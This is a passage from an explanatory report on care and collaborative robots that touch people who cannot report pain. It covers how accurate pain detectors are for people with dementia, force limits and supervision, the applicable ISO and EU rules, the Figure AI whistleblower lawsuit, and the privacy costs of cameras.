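The individual signs may be more useful than the total score. In a companion analysis of the same records, funded by PainChek, Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) linked higher pain levels to rapid breathing (20 times the odds), resisting care (13.5 times), noisy sounds (9 times) and a horizontal stretch of the mouth (4.6 times). These figures have the same circularity problem, but a robot can detect resistance with its existing joint sensors and noise with a microphone. A man who pushes back against the robot arm washing him may be in pain, cold or frightened, and easing off is sensible in each case.

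### Face analysis in people with dementia

Before software can read an expression, it usually has to find landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (*Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, 2019) tested seven landmark-finding programs on 44 cognitively healthy older people and 42 with dementia. The researchers filmed them at rest and while a physiotherapist moved them to find painful areas, which is close to what a care robot would do.

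All seven programs did worse on the people with dementia. The share of front-view pictures in which the landmarks were accurate enough was 8 to 22 percentage points lower for them than for healthy people. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose, where several signs of pain appear, than around the brows and jaw. On side views, the programs mostly failed for both groups. The researchers concluded that retraining couldn't remove the gap, though it did shrink it in the best program. After training on pictures of older people, that program placed landmarks accurately in 96% of the pictures of healthy people and 90% of those of people with dementia, up from 82% and 62%.

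Age may explain some of the gap. In a later selection from the same recordings, the people with dementia were about seven years older on average than the others, and software is less accurate on older faces.

In *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022) found that a commercial program detected only about a third of the facial movements that trained coders had marked in healthy adults feeling painful heat. The researchers had excluded 44 of the 126 people in the original study because their faces did not react reliably to the heat. If so many healthy people show little reaction to pain, a calm face in someone with dementia is weak evidence that the person is comfortable.

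More recent results look better. Taati and colleagues tried the detector from their synthetic-picture tests on real videos of older people. For people who were not in its training data, it ranked a painful frame above a painless one 79% of the time for those with dementia and 76% for healthy older people. So the disadvantage for people with dementia had disappeared, at least in this collection.

The detector's alarms would still be mostly wrong. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct across all possible alarm settings, was 40% for people with dementia. Coders who scored the faces again supplied the correct answers.

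In 2025, *Real-time evaluation of an automated computer vision system to monitor pain behavior* reported the first live trial, which tested the system on 65 older adults, all cognitively healthy. In the same year, Taati and colleagues reported that an evaluation was under way in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan, Canada. That evaluation should show how well the system works in poor light and when people turn away. But in a nursing home the system only has to alert a nurse, while a robot would need the result within a second or so.

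There seems to be no comparable body of tests on adults with cerebral palsy, intellectual disability or autism. A detector that works in dementia may not work for them, because expressions of pain are largely intact in dementia but may not be in these groups.

### A personal baseline

Comparing a person's face with a recording made before contact would work for a cheek that droops after a stroke, as well as for the always-low brows described earlier.

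Carers already record on paper how individual people show pain or distress. The revised version of FLACC, a pain scale for children that scores face, legs, activity, cry and consolability, lets parents add their child's own signs of pain. Carers use the Disability Distress Assessment Tool to record what a particular adult does when content and when distressed. A robot could watch for the signs in these records, such as "goes silent" or "rubs left ear".

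However, the baseline may already include pain. Sampson and colleagues recorded the type of pain for 54 of their hospital patients. All but one had chronic pain, and some also had acute pain. If someone's face shows pain at rest, the robot will treat that as normal and detect only additional pain. People also change from day to day with infections, drugs and poor sleep.

### A carer who knows the person

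A daughter or a long-serving nurse may recognise pain in a gesture that no scale includes. They can also take the situation into account, for example if they know that Victor hates having his collar touched. For people with very individual signs, such a carer is probably the best detector available.

But the people who know a patient best are often absent. Hospital staff may have met the patient only that morning, and care homes are short of staff. Carers who know a patient well can also stop noticing a groan that has gone on for months. The robot saves little work if a carer has to watch every second of contact, and people are poor at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong.

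### Lower force limits

Lower limits need no detector and protect people even if no one notices their pain. For someone who can't report pain, a designer could start from the cautious benchmark described earlier, which uses 35% of the Magdeburg limits.

This is too little force for some tasks. A person weighing 60 kg presses down with about 590 N, so a robot lifting them would need at least 12 separate contact areas to keep each contact below 49 N, which is 35% of the Magdeburg limit for the thigh.

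A low force on the skin can also hurt a joint. A sideways pull of 15 N at the wrist, about 55 centimetres from the shoulder, puts as much torque on the shoulder as holding a 1.5 kg weight at arm's length. A healthy shoulder can easily withstand this, but one that has partly slipped out of its socket after a stroke may not. Where nerve pain makes a light touch unbearable, any force strong enough to be useful will hurt.

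A limit based on pain does not work for people without sensation. They need limits on how far each joint may bend and how long any patch of skin may carry a load, and a carer should inspect the skin afterwards. A robot can measure joint angles and loading times well, but there is not enough medical data to know precisely how much load a particular weakened leg can take.

### No unsupervised contact

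The most cautious rule would let a robot touch these people only when someone who can stop it is in the room. This rule would have prevented the worst outcome in most of the cases above, such as a trapped arm that nobody noticed for an hour.

People who can't report pain often need the most physical help, so banning robots from touching them could leave them waiting for a carer who is too busy to come. Human carers hurt people as well, and some patients might prefer to be washed by a machine. Having someone supervise the robot also fails when the supervisor can't tell when the person is in pain either.

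Even so, this seems the right starting point for anyone who can neither report pain nor reliably stop the robot, along with low forces and a record of how that person shows distress. The rule can be looser for some tasks. A robot that fetches a blanket needs no supervision for pain, and one that holds out a sleeve for the person to push an arm into needs less than one that pulls the sleeve on. For lifting, stretching a joint or dressing a painful limb, no detector tested so far is good enough to replace the person in the room.

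## Which rules protect people outside the factory?

The best-known rules for cobots don't apply when a robot pulls a sleeve over Victor's arm. ISO 10218-2, which now contains the force and pressure limits, is a standard for industrial robots. Its scope (ISO, 2025) excludes healthcare of a person, aids for physically impaired people, household products, service robots that the public can reach, and machines that lift or transport people. It also excludes hazards that arise when the public or "non-working adults" have access to a robot.

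The standard can therefore cover a robot arm in one room but not the same arm in the next. A cobot that packs rolls in a bakery's back room is covered, but one that hands coffee to customers probably isn't. ISO doesn't count laboratory automation as medical use, so the standard can apply to a robot that sorts a hospital's blood samples, but not to one that washes its patients. It also wouldn't cover a robot that plays chess against children at a public tournament.

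The exclusions make sense because the limits come mostly from tests on healthy adults, and nobody has shown that they protect a child or a frail person. But no other standard offers comparable numerical limits for the people left out.

### Standards for service robots and humanoids

ISO 13482 is the main standard for robots that serve people outside factories and hospitals. The current edition dates from 2014 and covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that physically assist the wearer or user, and machines that carry a person. It gives designers little guidance on contact force. According to its scope, no exhaustive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for impacts existed when it was published. Designers have to assess the risks of their own robot and justify the forces they choose.

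ISO listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. It will apply to service robots in personal and commercial use. ISO's summary mentions requirements based on the conditions of physical contact but gives no force values. The 2024 draft contained no requirements for carrying people. If the final text has none either, a robot that lifts someone from bed to wheelchair may fall outside both ISO 13482 and ISO 10218-2. Its maker would then have to turn to medical-device rules or the standards for patient hoists.

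ISO 13482 also excludes medical robots. For example, a motorised frame that bends a stiff knee as treatment is a medical device. A separate standard, IEC 80601-2-78, covers rehabilitation robots.

Cutting a humanoid robot's power can make it fall on someone. According to the original proposal for ISO 25785-1, which MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1* reproduces, ISO 10218 didn't deal with the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excluded machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482 didn't apply in industry. The new standard is meant to fill these gaps for legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power.

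It will not protect people at home, because ISO limits it to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict public access. ISO refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. It covers only the robot, and a planned second part will cover how companies put such robots to work.

| Robot and setting | Main standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cobot in a factory | ISO 10218-2 | Published in 2025, with force and pressure limits as guidance |
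| Humanoid in a workplace closed to the public | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| Non-medical care or home robot | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current, second edition awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| Rehabilitation robot | IEC 80601-2-78 | Published in 2019 |

A committee draft is an early stage, followed by a wider vote on an enquiry draft, a final draft and publication. *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that the humanoid standard was still a working draft in June 2025, so it moved up one stage in a year. The final draft of ISO 13482 reached the approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/FDIS 13482*, and was still there eleven months later. Publishing the humanoid standard in 2027 would be quick by comparison.

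### The Figure AI lawsuit

While the committees work, a dispute about how hard a humanoid can hit has reached court. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoids for factories and, eventually, homes. He sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

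Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel says he ran impact tests in July 2025. He says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about six millimetres deep in the steel door. According to him, the company more or less abandoned an emergency-stop project and dropped a safety feature because someone disliked how it looked.

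A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (6 December 2026) reports that none of the claims had been tested at trial.

The case may end without anyone establishing how hard the robot hits, because it is an employment case. The law firm DDG sets out its legal basis in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). One of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, so he could win even if his measurements turned out to be wrong. Another presumes retaliation when an employer fires someone within 90 days of a safety complaint, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gruendel says he lost his job on 2 September 2025,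 days after his most detailed warnings. He also says he received a $10,000 raise the day after the impact tests. If documents confirm the raise, it would weaken the claim that he performed poorly, though a raise in July doesn't rule out complaints about his work in August.

The factor of twenty is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold it multiplies. Twenty times the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the face would be 1,300 N, and twenty times the limit for a bump on the thigh would be 8,800 N. The result also depends on the measuring device, and a robot's hardest blow in a test may be very different from what it does in normal work.

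If the figure is right, though, and the arm hits at twenty times the pain threshold, then by the cobot formula it would have to move at a twentieth of its speed to bring the impact down to the threshold. Futurism reports that robots of the same model, Figure 02, had worked at a BMW plant in the US for 11 months.

Figure is now testing its robots in homes. According to the company's own results from September 2026, reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., its software completed 237 of 420 household trials in 30 homes where it had not trained. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, says the company would sell to consumers only after proving safety and reliability. To prove this, Figure would have to choose its own contact forces, because the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 doesn't supply them. American makers generally don't need approval before they sell a consumer product, but the Consumer Product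 Safety Commission can seek a recall if the product turns out to be dangerous.

### What EU law requires of machines that touch people

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers more settings than the cobot standard. It isn't limited to workplaces, although another law covers ordinary household appliances. It replaces a 2006 directive, which applies until 20 January 2027. Countries don't have to write the new requirements into national law, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment.

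Annex III contains the "essential health and safety requirements" for a machine's design, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Makers have to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, taking precautions that suit whether people share a space with the machine or interact with it directly. They also have to deal with the psychological stress that the interaction may cause. A machine whose behaviour evolves through learning has to respond to people appropriately and communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

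The regulation therefore requires designers to prevent distress, even when the person feels no pain. A dressing robot that announces "I'm going to lift your left arm" before it moves would help meet these rules. But Annex III contains no force limits and doesn't require a robot to detect pain. The builder of a factory robot can cite ISO 10218, but the maker of a care robot has less guidance and must explain in its own risk assessment why 20 N on an old woman's forearm is acceptable.

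If the maker adds a pain detector, the detector's legal status can depend on what the maker says it is for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, narrowed what the Act counts as a safety component. Under its explanatory text, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it is meant only for convenience or user assistance. This distinction matters most for medical robots, since machine builders should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

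A maker could use this to avoid scrutiny by marketing a pain detector as a comfort feature. In one way that would be honest, because no current detector is reliable enough for a patient's safety to depend on it. But a nurse who reads "detects discomfort" in a brochure may well leave the patient alone with the robot, so the maker would have to state clearly what the feature can't do.

### Does the AI Act treat pain as an emotion?

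The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, but the ban appears not to cover a cobot that watches a worker's face for pain. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its example of an excluded system is one that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, guide courts in reading the law but don't bind them as its articles do, though the wording of this one is clear.

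Detecting distress is different, because fear and upset are emotions. The recital's list of emotions includes happiness, sadness, contempt and amusement, but not fear. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the list isn't exhaustive, so fear almost certainly counts.

The same analysis finds that the boundaries between emotions, visible expressions and physical states are not easy to draw. They are very blurred for robots, because detectors confuse pain with fear and some can only sort faces into emotions. A program that uses "afraid" or "angry" as a stand-in for "hurt" is still inferring emotions, even though its purpose is to find pain.

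The recital also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures or movements, as long as nobody uses them to infer emotions. A simpler design, in which the robot eases off whenever someone grimaces or jerks an arm away and doesn't infer why, would probably not count as emotion recognition.

Even real emotion recognition is legal at work in some cases. Under *Recital 44*, the ban should not cover systems sold strictly for medical or safety reasons. A system that stops a robot arm because the worker beside it looks frightened seems to qualify. It probably wouldn't if the employer also stored the readings to see which workers were nervous, because the system would no longer be strictly for safety.

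The ban concerns workplaces and education, so it wouldn't normally prevent a care robot from detecting a patient's distress. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* still requires the organisation using the system to inform people who are subject to emotion recognition. Someone with advanced dementia may not understand or remember the notice, so in practice a relative or legal representative would have to receive it too.

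### What cameras and microphones cost patients

An organisation using a pain detector that falls outside the emotion rules must still comply with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to health information, which includes a record of when a patient's shoulder hurt. The organisation needs a specific legal ground to process it, such as the patient's explicit consent or the provision of care by professionals bound to secrecy.

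A camera on a washing robot films people naked. It may also film the nurse, the patient in the next bed and visiting relatives. A microphone picks up far more conversation than groans, including conversations with a doctor or a daughter. Force sensor data is much less intimate, but a log of joint loads can still show that a patient struggled against the robot every morning.

The protection patients get in return varies. A camera adds little for someone who can speak and press a button. It should be off by default, but the patient should be able to turn it on as an extra check.

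The case for a camera is stronger for people like Victor, who can't say that something hurts. The camera may catch a grimace while the carer is looking at the sleeve. But these patients are also the least able to consent, and someone still needs to be in the room. It would be reasonable to allow the camera if a representative agrees and recording is kept to a minimum.

The robot can limit what it records. It can analyse the images on board, act on the result and delete them immediately. It can also switch the camera on only during contact and for a few seconds beforehand, to record the resting face. If it washes and dresses someone for 40 minutes a day, the camera is off 97% of the time.

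Deleting everything prevents anyone from checking afterwards whether the detector missed a painful moment or fails more often on older faces. The EU's 2026 amendment lets more organisations, including those that use an AI system but didn't build it, process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. A care home could keep recordings from a small group of patients who agreed to it, or whose representatives did, and delete the rest.

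Makers of home robots have a commercial reason to keep much more footage than they need to detect pain. When Figure signed a computing deal in September 2026, Adcock said the company was "largely constrained by data and compute". Footage of a robot helping someone out of a bath would be valuable training data. Consent to a camera that monitors for pain shouldn't count as consent to training on the footage, and a maker should ask for each separately.

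Workers face a different risk because a cobot that learns how much force hurts each of them also produces a list of who is most sensitive, which an employer could use when deciding whom to keep on. A speed setting that workers can lower themselves, without giving a reason and without the robot storing who did it, would protect sensitive workers without creating such a list.
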